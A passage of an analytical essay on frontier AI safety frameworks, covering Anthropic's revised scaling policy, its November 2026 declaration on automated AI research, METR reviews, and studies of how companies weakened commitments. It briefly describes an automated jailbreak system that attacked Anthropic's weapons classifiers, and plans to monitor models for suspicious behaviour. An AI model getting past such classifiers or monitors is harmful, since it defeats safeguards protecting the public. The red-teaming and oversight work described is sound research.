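The rewrite is a partial test of why the old policy worked. Karnofsky thinks most of the old policy's force came from everyone in the company knowing that a goal was public and had the leaders' support. If he is right, goals should still get results without the threat of a pause. Anthropic's Roadmap (2026) logs each change to the goals, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves their original wording.

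| Goal | Original target | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Done by 2 April |
| Report internally on how keeping customer data for longer could improve safeguards | 1 April 2026 | Done on 29 March, with no new goal afterwards |
| List what an extremely secure research environment would need, with costs and timelines | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then broadly achieved |
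| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Counted as met on 8 July |
| Check training data and model behaviour against Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside bounty hunters | 1 January 2027 | Done on 6 October |

The jailbreak goal is the best evidence for Karnofsky's view. Anthropic had called it a research problem and rated its confidence as only moderate. It built an automated system to attack three generations of its weapons classifiers, using eight questions from its bounty programmes. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched it in the other. The system took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic finished almost three months early with no threat of a pause,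 although stronger models probably made the task easier than it had looked in February.

Most of the other successes are less informative. Anthropic was highly confident that it could write the report on customer data and choose some research projects, so meeting those goals is little evidence that publishing them changed anything. Although the company was starting a major safety project on customer data, it declined to set a further goal on the subject because it thought other internal processes would provide enough pressure without a public target.

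The secure research environment is closer to the work that had stalled under ASL-4. In May 2026 Anthropic delayed it by four and a half months to speed up ordinary security improvements, which Karnofsky had said the old policy led the company to neglect. Anthropic also doubted then that isolated networks could be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had not focused on the matching physical protections. It had also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from the expected weights. Requiring a small first step seems to have produced more work on very strong security than requiring full protection had, but Anthropic's models and the threats to them had also changed since February.

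Anthropic treated the constitution goal more loosely than a binding clause would allow. It had promised to check a representative sample of its training data, but it stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. It also tested its arguments for the models' good behaviour less extensively than it had intended. It retired the goal in its current form eighteen days after the target date and did not set a new dated goal for alignment. Dropping checks that find nothing is reasonable, but Anthropic alone made the decision, and outsiders have only its description of the results.

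Publishing an assessment can also affect what a developer does even when it sets no target. Anthropic wrote a public report on its safeguards when it activated ASL-3, and Karnofsky has since seen many decisions about exempting users from the classifiers or changing how they work. People in those discussions often pointed out that they would have to explain any weakening in the next update. He likes this pressure because it discourages risky changes without forbidding any particular one. It also applies whether or not a model is near a threshold, so it could matter more than the threshold itself for a company still far from one. Its strength depends on how closely people read the explanations. In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Mowshowitz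 (thezvi) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust did not use this power for the August report.

### What rivals copy

Karnofsky used to think that companies would compete over the text of their policies, and that better text would lead to better conduct. He now expects that companies will adopt policies, a few will do good work in the spirit of those policies because they have committed staff, and the others will then feel pressure to match whatever they can see of that work.

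On this account, a policy does very little by itself in a company where nobody cares about the risk. Karnofsky says that a commitment made only to look good probably has little or no effect, and that the company will abandon it when it would clearly constrain what the company does. Outside pressure could still lead such a company to hire people who take the risk seriously, but only if outsiders judge it by its actions rather than its written commitments. A company far behind the leader would then change its conduct mostly in response to the leader's actual work, much as players in the race experiment responded to their rival's last move.

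This version of the race to the top is more realistic about paperwork, but rivals can still be misled by the work they see. They can tell that Anthropic published a long report, but not easily whether the classifiers behind it had a gap. Companies may also copy only the parts that suit them. Williams and Freund worry that others will take the rewrite as permission to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

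### The research threshold in November 2026

Anthropic declared on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the policy allows two ways of meeting it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of improvement, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the earlier rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" this.

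METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's first Risk Report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. The report relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. It also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

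The public version of the second Risk Report, released in August, stated that AI was speeding up research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two but called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one set of figures in the private version implied a speedup factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public position changed quickly over the next three months.

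| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public Risk Report | Acceleration of less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | First version of the prospectus for selling shares | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and Anthropic might "imminently" meet the threshold |
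| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, though the judgement is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. It makes sense to let expectations trigger this threshold, because Anthropic can measure faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. A company that waited for clear measurements would start its precautions late.

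METR had published its own findings five days before the declaration, after about eleven weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff. Its central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that most of the gain probably came from AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the underlying benchmark figure as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. But Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports METR's warnings that the acceleration might not extend to messier tasks that are harder to grade, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress.

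In the same investigation, staff using the company's most capable internal model said they were about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI, while the models were improving roughly twice as fast. The two figures measure different things, and the policy distinguishes researchers' productivity from the pace of progress. Still, anyone relying on employees' impressions of how much a tool or policy changed their work should expect large errors.

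Experts disagreed about whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as plausible that the company had done so with its models of 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR also agreed with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought after reading the findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, as quoted by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

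Outsiders cannot resolve the disagreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, defended the redactions by arguing that the details would show other developers how to go faster. The withheld material includes forecasts for future models, which matter most to a declaration based on expectation. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it depends on the companies for access and helped invent this kind of policy.

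The new threshold describes much the same capability as AI R&D-5 did. Karnofsky expected that declaring AI R&D-5 met under the old policy would require Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. He predicted that honest assessments would be easier once the consequences were milder, and nine months later Anthropic declared the new threshold met while still uncertain about its newest model. This fits his prediction, but Anthropic made the declaration in a prospectus, where a company can be sued for misleading investors, and only days after METR published its findings. Either the legal risk or METR's findings could have led Anthropic to be just as candid under the old policy.

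Declaring the threshold met seems to require little that Anthropic was not already planning. At this threshold, the policy relies mainly on the Roadmap goals. Anthropic had already met the goal on finding jailbreaks and retired the one on the constitution. Another, due on 1 January 2027, is to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic recommends stricter measures to the industry but won't commit to following them on its own. It says it is still evaluating what meeting the threshold implies. Anthropic has made the threshold easier to acknowledge by attaching fewer obligations to it, which also reduces the incentive to prepare early.

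Anthropic has nonetheless slowed down once without a clause that obliged it to. After dropping its implied promise to pause, it postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. This partly supports Karnofsky's view that a company can give up time for safety without committing to it in advance. But in September Anthropic's chief executive had publicly urged the whole industry to slow down, and the company would have looked hypocritical if it had pressed ahead at full speed.

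## How the commitments spread and how their texts changed

Twelve AI developers had published safety frameworks by mid-February 2025, seven of them within fifteen days of one another. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects and dates every public version of these documents.

| Date | First framework from | Outside event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | |
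| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Seoul summit four days later |
| 17 June 2024 | Naver, a South Korean internet company | |
| 2 July 2024 | Magic, an American coding start-up | |
| 3–9 February 2025 | Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon | |
| 10–11 February 2025 | xAI (a draft), Cohere | Paris summit |
| 17 February 2025 | NVIDIA | |
| July 2025 | Nobody new | EU publishes its code of practice |
| 1 January 2026 | Nobody new | California's SB 53 takes effect |
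| 1 January 2027 | | New York's RAISE Act takes effect |

Sixteen AI developers promised at Seoul to publish a framework before the Paris summit, and Magic, NVIDIA and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined them later. Ten of the original sixteen had published by the end of the summit, and NVIDIA published six days late. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework: MiniMax, 01.AI, Zhipu AI, Mistral AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The list leaves out IBM, which summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

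An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that companies had announced over half of the frameworks that year. Those announcements all came in the first seven weeks. Zhu still counted only twelve developers with frameworks in September 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June, found no published framework at Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai (Zhipu's new name). In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objected to the index's approach, arguing that its customers can build their own controls into models they download.

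*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes commitments that seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed in December 2024. The companies agreed to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. These are standing duties, and the passages the paper quotes don't mention a capability threshold. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partner Concordia AI published a threshold framework in July 2025, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. They meant it as an example for developers, but none of the large Chinese companies seems to have published its own version.

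The reason may be that these companies answer to a different audience. Since August 2023, many providers of public AI services in China have had to register their models and pass a government security assessment that mostly concerns content. A company that needs the regulator's approval gains little by publishing a policy for foreign researchers. Official guidance is still developing. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported a third version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026.

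### Imitation or a deadline

The governments' deadline determined when most companies published their first frameworks. After Magic published its framework, no other company published a first one for seven months, and then seven appeared around the Paris summit. Google DeepMind's first framework also came out just before a summit. If companies had mainly been copying one another, each new framework should have made the next one more likely, which doesn't fit the seven-month gap.

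But the thresholds and response plans that the Seoul commitments called for were METR's idea, and Anthropic had already put them into practice. Imitation and government pressure therefore worked together, as companies followed the first adopters' example by a date set at the summits.

The pressure was also mild. As Zhang and colleagues note, eight of the twenty signatories failed to publish the promised framework, and they don't seem to have suffered for it. In Granovetter's terms, the eight either need more than twelve others to publish first or do not compare themselves with the companies that have published. Some companies may also have published because they expected a law, since the EU was drafting its code of practice in the months before the Paris summit.

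Anthropic claims that its policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow "within a few months", which is plausible but hard to verify. OpenAI took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight. METR was promoting the same idea to several parties at the time, and the UK government published its own list of recommended safety processes in October 2023. Either might have led both companies to write something similar without Anthropic's example.

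A distinctive detail shared by two companies' documents is better evidence of copying. Naver's 2024 framework set a goal of testing its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. Anthropic's rule at the time was to test every three months, or sooner after a fourfold rise in effective compute. Naver probably did not arrive at such a similar rule by itself. It was well behind the leading developers and had little direct incentive to adopt one, so this looks like the effect of a norm, at least on what the company wrote. In July 2026, Naver replaced the rule with assessments before and after launch.

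Williams and Freund say that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. But its more unusual features spread much less than its general structure, and most companies never adopted a firm testing schedule like Anthropic's.

### What the followers copied

In December 2025, METR compared the elements of the twelve frameworks. Nine had capability thresholds, but those from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA did not, so a quarter of the companies usually credited with threshold commitments had published something looser. Seven frameworks promised full elicitation, a serious attempt to draw out everything a model can do before concluding that it is below a threshold. Magic and xAI had thresholds without that promise, which makes it easier to conclude that a model is below them.

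Such a count does not distinguish a passing mention from a detailed procedure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) measured how fully each company addressed each subject. It scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria were grouped into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others checked it for consistency.

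| Element | Frameworks containing it (METR) | How fully companies addressed it (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 of 12 | Highest score 40% |
| Accountability | 12 | Seven companies score 0% on internal audit |
| Security for model weights | 11 | From 0% to 74% |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | All score below 25% on defining how much risk is acceptable |
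| Timing of tests | 9 | Seven score 10% or less on how often they will test |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Highest score 50% |
| Full elicitation | 7 | Five score 0%, OpenAI scores 90% |

The overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best provision on every criterion would score 54%. Most of the better ideas had therefore not spread, even though every company could read the others' frameworks. For example, Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, but eight companies scored 0% for having an executive in charge of AI risk.

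The low scores partly result from the method. Stelling and colleagues chose a standard from industries with decades of practice, and they marked down wording such as "may consider". They scored only the frameworks, so a company with good unpublished procedures would score badly. Their organisation, SaferAI, had also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. They disclose this, but it could have influenced the framework or the score.

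Followers generally promised less than leaders. The five companies that Stelling and colleagues class as leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) score about 25% on average, and the other seven average 15%. Companies outside the leading five did have the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria, so Stelling and colleagues raise the possibility that followers write the most ambitious frameworks, since a developer far from any threshold can promise a lot and expect to give up little. But most followers seem to have done only enough to have a framework, which is closer to the empty conformity that Meyer and Rowan described than to an attempt to impress anyone.

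### How the texts changed

Zhu focused on what happened when companies revised their frameworks. Seven of the twelve companies had issued at least two labelled versions by September 2026. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, sentence by sentence, and coded 710 commitments. A commitment was any statement binding the company to a practice, whether worded as "must" or only "may". A change counted as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a result.

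| Revision | Earlier commitments | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Meta, April 2026 | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
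| Naver, July 2026 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI, four revisions, 2025–26 | 175 | 43 | 23 | 22 |

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened or removed the commitment or moved it out of the framework. Zhu's headline figure of 75% is therefore a share of the changes, not of all earlier commitments. Companies left roughly 43% of the earlier commitments materially unchanged, and they weakened, removed or moved about the same share. They also added 173 new commitments, so additions and strengthenings together slightly outnumber those 230 changes. However, this comparison gives a new optional commitment the same weight as a removed mandatory one, and Meta alone accounts for a third of the additions.

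Some revisions weakened the commitments considerably. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as a substantial acceleration in AI progress, for instance to twice the 2020–2024 rate. It removed the figure and the dates, leaving only a comparison with "historical rates". Meta, which had said it would not release a high-risk model, now says it would release one with safeguards. OpenAI had said it would continue to give outside researchers and governments access for testing, but now leaves third-party evaluation to its own discretion.

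xAI's revision of August 2025 is the most suspicious because of its timing. The drafts of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, and the August version left them out. In between, according to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released Grok 4, whose abilities in cyber tests exceeded the draft thresholds. A company that wanted to avoid its own trigger would behave in this way. But the February document was labelled a draft, and xAI published no explanation, so its reasons are unknown.

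The leaders' revisions also fit the idea that companies loosen commitments as they get closer to the thresholds. OpenAI weakened 73% of its earlier commitments in April 2025, soon after saying that one of its systems was on the cusp of helping novices make known biological threats. Anthropic weakened 81% in February 2026, when it expected to reach higher thresholds whose requirements it could not meet alone. Microsoft weakened only 22%. But Naver, which is far behind all three, weakened 65%, and leaders also have more experience of which commitments don't work, which could also explain their revisions. Five followers (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA) had never issued a new version, perhaps because nothing had yet tested their commitments.

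Zhu also checked whether someone reading only the company's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn of each change. Companies gave such an account for eight of the twelve revisions, covering 392 material changes.

- They clearly announced 36% of the changes.
- For another 34%, they mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction.
- They did not mention the remaining 30%.

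The 64% of changes classed as "silent" covers the last two groups. On this strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. If we count only changes that the company never mentioned, the difference almost disappears, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. Companies therefore seem to have been vaguer about weakenings, but not much more likely to leave them unmentioned. xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions.

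### How far to trust the coding

A Claude model first coded the rows, following Zhu's written rules. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually. The model repeated the full coding three times, and Zhu re-examined every row where any of those runs disagreed with the existing code. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty rows as a further check.

The coders agreed closely about whether a commitment had weakened, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much less about whether the company had announced the change. That score was about 0.6, below the usual minimum even for tentative conclusions. The share of changes that companies never mentioned also fell from 53% to 30% during the re-examination. It is therefore less reliable than the strict figure, which moved only from 67% to 64%.

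Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disagreements, and no other human coded the texts independently. One rule also favours the main finding, because it counts a change as a weakening even if the change strengthened the commitment in another respect. Excluding those mixed cases reduces the share of weakenings from 75% to 70%. Excluding any single developer leaves the share between 67% and 78%. The use of Anthropic's models doesn't seem to have biased the results in Anthropic's favour, since Anthropic has the most weakenings in the data.

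Zhu's counts also allow a rough check on the illustrative model above, which gave a clause a 70% chance of surviving each year. Across the eight revisions with a published account, companies weakened, removed or relocated 187 of 361 commitments, which had been in force for about a year on average. At that rate, a commitment has about a 60% chance of surviving a year intact. If only removal counts, the chance is about 92%. The break-even distance for preparing would be a little over three years in the first case and about eight in the second. Both estimates leave out frameworks that nobody revised, so they probably understate how durable commitments are. They also average over clauses of very different importance, and Anthropic's promise to pause was among those removed.

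### What the new laws changed

The new laws have not yet visibly increased the number of developers with public frameworks. They may have led some developers to write frameworks that the public cannot see, because companies that sign the EU code must give their framework to the EU's AI Office. The laws have mostly affected companies that already had a policy. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect, and xAI issued a new version of its framework on 30 December. OpenAI followed with a second governance document in May 2026.

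SB 53 makes a voluntary promise enforceable once a large developer has put it in the required framework, but lets the developer decide most of what the framework contains. Stelling and colleagues give the maximum fine as $1 million per violation, and Zhang and colleagues report that New York will allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. Such a fine adds almost nothing to the incentive to prepare compared with the $500 million loss in the illustrative model, though the publicity could hurt the developer more than the fine.

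A fine for breaking one's own rules could also encourage companies to write rules that are hard to break. xAI had required its models to be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a standard test, but in June 2026 it replaced this limit with a general statement about acceptable risk. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to every twelve, citing regulatory obligations. The EU code calls for a review at least every twelve months, so Microsoft seems to have reduced its commitment to the legal minimum.

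Zhu's figures do not show that this happened generally. Before 2026, 78% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% afterwards, and a dozen revisions are too few to attribute the difference to the law. Companies did not become more open about their changes either. SB 53 requires a published justification for any material modification within thirty days, and the EU code requires a changelog, but a company can satisfy both without listing each promise it has altered. Zhu proposes requiring such a list. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, but did not do so for version 3.0.

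According to Zhang and colleagues, the EU code requires companies to estimate when their models might pass the highest risk tier they have defined. This duty could matter a good deal to developers far from a threshold because it applies from the first day and keeps their attention on it, much like the forecasts in METR's template for developers behind the frontier.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

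The leading developers adopted clauses that let them do less if their rivals do less, in the same order as they had adopted their frameworks. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened this to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI added a similar clause that allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without them. In September 2025 Google DeepMind began to consider how much risk its model would add to the risk competitors had already created.

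Three leading companies adopted such clauses within a year, although no summit agreement or law called for them. Imitation is therefore more likely here than in the rush before the Paris summit, since a company that sees its rivals reserve the right to do less has an obvious reason to reserve it too. But the companies also faced the same competition and could have reached the same conclusion separately.

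By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and the Future of Life Institute says some had made them conditional on what competitors did. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, but the main examples are easy to confirm in the companies' own documents.

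Stelling and colleagues warn that if each company measures itself against the others, one company's lower standard becomes the baseline for the rest. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also contains a clause that could raise standards, in which Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and it can match them at a similar cost. Williams and Freund hope that other companies will copy this clause, which would give the race to the top some basis in the companies' written commitments. Because of the cost condition, the clause would probably spread inexpensive improvements first.

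If a threshold is defined relative to other models, a developer behind the frontier can avoid triggering it. Meta's 2025 framework applied its thresholds only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. By late March 2025, Meta had also replaced the file with one that had the same version number but no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones. A model that trails the leaders rarely enables anything unique, so a company that stayed six months behind could keep such a threshold for years without reaching it.

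## What developers far below the thresholds do

A company can publish thresholds and never test whether its models have reached them, so evidence of what companies do has to come from outside the frameworks. The widest scoring of conduct that includes companies well behind the leaders covers eight older voluntary commitments, which the White House persuaded fifteen AI companies to sign in 2023. These include testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do. Apple signed in July 2024.

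### Sixteen companies and the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the sixteen companies had published by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has its own staff try to make its models misbehave (internal red-teaming). A company earned a point only if its public documents showed it met the indicator. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

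The commitments of a company behind the frontier depended on when it signed. For the seven companies that signed in July 2023, the text covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. On a literal reading, a company whose next model only matched GPT-4 had no obligations for that model. For the eight companies that signed in September, the White House changed the scope to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, so even a company far behind OpenAI would have duties when it improved on its own models, whatever the new model could do.

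The September text therefore comes close to imposing an ongoing duty on followers, while the July text exempted them. If the wording had driven conduct, the September signatories should have scored relatively well, but they averaged 45%, against 69% for the July group.

The date of signing probably matters little in itself. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024, and those six averaged 74%. Inflection, the seventh, scored 37%, below the September average, perhaps because most of its staff had moved to Microsoft in March 2024. The Forum publishes technical guidance, so it may spread good practice among its members. But its members are also the largest companies with the strongest models, and Amazon and Meta scored 67% each after joining only seven months before the scoring period ended. They can't have built everything behind those scores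 in that time.

The averages hide a sharper difference on the indicators closest to capability thresholds.

| What a company's public documents show | Six Forum members | Other ten companies |
|---|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 6 | 10 |
| Tests its models with an internal red team | 6 | 1 |
| Brings in outside red-teamers | 4 | 4 |
| Covers every risk area the commitments list | 2 | 0 |
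| Publishes safety evaluations | 5 | 0 |
| Shares non-public safety information with the government | 2 | 0 |

All sixteen companies report capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since companies sell capabilities. None of the ten outside the Forum published safety evaluations. Several of the ten, such as Palantir and Salesforce, are not mainly model developers, and some of the commitments make little sense for them. But the gap remains if we count only Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia and Stability AI, which train their own models and average 44%.

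These scores probably understate what these companies do. A zero means only that the scorers found no adequate public document, and it is hard to believe that nine of the ten companies never had an employee try to break a model before release. The companies had not promised to publish most of this information. The wording is vague enough that two scorers working separately agreed on only 76% of the initial scores.

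Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results. The figures differ because the paper gives Palantir a zero in one place and full marks in another. On either figure, at least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero. Secrecy explains some of this, since a company may not want to describe its defences to potential attackers. Meta, which also scored zero, had publicly released the weights of its main models.

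The larger problem is that nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the scores don't measure the effect of signing. A follower that scored 44% might have scored 44% without signing, or 20%. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment six months after making it, partly so that outsiders can tell what changed.

### Nine developers in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covered fewer companies but looked more closely at dangerous capabilities. Its staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June, and five of the nine companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. The table below shows in how many of five risk areas each company reported testing its flagship model. The areas are chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, misalignment, and manipulation.

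| Developer | Signed at Seoul | Public framework | Risk areas tested | Outside testing before release | Overall score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 5 | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 4 | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 5 | Yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 4 | Yes | 1.32 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 4 | None reported | 0.65 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | No | 0 | None | 0.88 |
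| Mistral | Yes | No | 0 | None reported | 0.33 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | 0 | None reported | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 0 | None reported | 0.47 |

Z.ai and Mistral, which signed at Seoul but published no framework, look much like Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed. None of the four reported a dangerous-capability test as part of a risk assessment, and the average overall scores are 0.61 for the signatories and 0.67 for the others. The comparison covers only four companies, but there is reason to expect this result, because a company that signs without writing a framework has no threshold of its own to prepare for or avoid.

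All five companies that had published a framework tested for weapons and cyber risks, and none of the other four reported doing so. However, the five are also American-owned, and most are at or near the frontier. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model. China had no binding national rule on such risks in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. So the companies with frameworks are largely the ones the law covers, although the law cannot explain the tests that American companies ran before 2026.

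I would put little weight on the overall scores.

Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, including whether a company signed the Seoul commitments and whether it answered the Institute's own survey, so a company that tests in private may score no better than one that doesn't test. The counts of tests also depend on disclosure, and the Institute had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful. xAI's count makes its testing look stronger than it was, since most of its tests were standard question sets and benchmarks. None of the nine companies, including the leaders, reported a controlled trial of whether its flagship model helps people do dangerous things, or an independent review of its safety evaluations.

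The index leaves out weight security because companies rarely disclose it, so a follower could spend heavily on it or spend nothing and get the same grade. This omission is unfortunate because early preparation should show most clearly in safeguards that take a long time to build, as weight security does.

### Signatories without a framework

By September 2026, Mistral and Z.ai were nineteen months late with the frameworks they had promised at Seoul.

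Z.ai told the Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing of its GLM-5 model before release. But its technical report gives a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which measures whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Anthropic uses the same benchmark to assess the cyber risk of its own models. Z.ai published the score as a sign of skill and did not name a level at which it would do anything differently. It had already done the sort of cheap measurement that METR, in its template, asks of companies behind the frontier, and it could have added a cut-off in one sentence. Z.ai probably ran the test more to impress customers than because it had signed the Seoul commitments.

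Mistral's case is harder to interpret because it signed the EU code of practice and so may have given the AI Office a framework that the public cannot see. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 and are enforceable from 2 August 2026. The Institute's evidence therefore comes from the year between those dates, when Mistral had legal duties but the European Commission could not yet demand information or order a recall.

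Three days after enforcement began, Mistral released Shieldstral, a small model that checks text and images against rules a developer writes as yes-or-no questions. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026) describes a tool for other developers. Moderating their content does not assess what Mistral's own models can do, so the timing does not show that Mistral was responding to enforcement. Mistral has argued that its customers can build their own controls, and Shieldstral is a product for customers who want to do that.

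### Magic and its coding benchmark

Magic is probably the best example of a small developer that published a threshold while well below it and then kept training. Its AGI Readiness Policy of July 2024 set the threshold at a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Once its models passed that score, Magic would have to put full tests for dangerous capabilities in place before developing the models much further or releasing them. Until then, the policy required Magic to do little except keep measuring its models' scores.

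On 8 September 2026, Magic reported matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading model with downloadable weights, using about a fiftieth of the computation (*>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, 2026). The run cost around $500,000. Magic then scaled up tenfold, for about $4 million, and beat every publicly available base model on perplexity.

The announcement reports perplexity, which is not the measure in Magic's policy, so it doesn't show whether Magic has reached its trigger. But a model this strong would very likely pass 50% on LiveCodeBench after ordinary further training. Magic does not seem to have published a LiveCodeBench score for the new model or the tests that passing 50% would require. It may have run the tests privately, and it may not be planning a release soon.

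New laws are unlikely to make Magic test its models. The first of these runs used about half of GPT-3's training computation, so the larger one used roughly 1.6 × 10^24 operations. That is about a sixth of the amount at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and under 2% of the amount at which SB 53 applies to a developer. Magic's own policy is therefore almost the only rule that would make it test. A benchmark score was a sensible trigger for a company like this, because one based on raw computation would have missed the advance.

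Magic's distance from the threshold could also disappear quickly. But in 2024, a company with little computing power might reasonably have expected to take years to reach it, and so would have had only a weak direct incentive to build tests early. The public record fits that prediction, but it would look the same if Magic had forgotten about the policy.

### xAI and its deadlines

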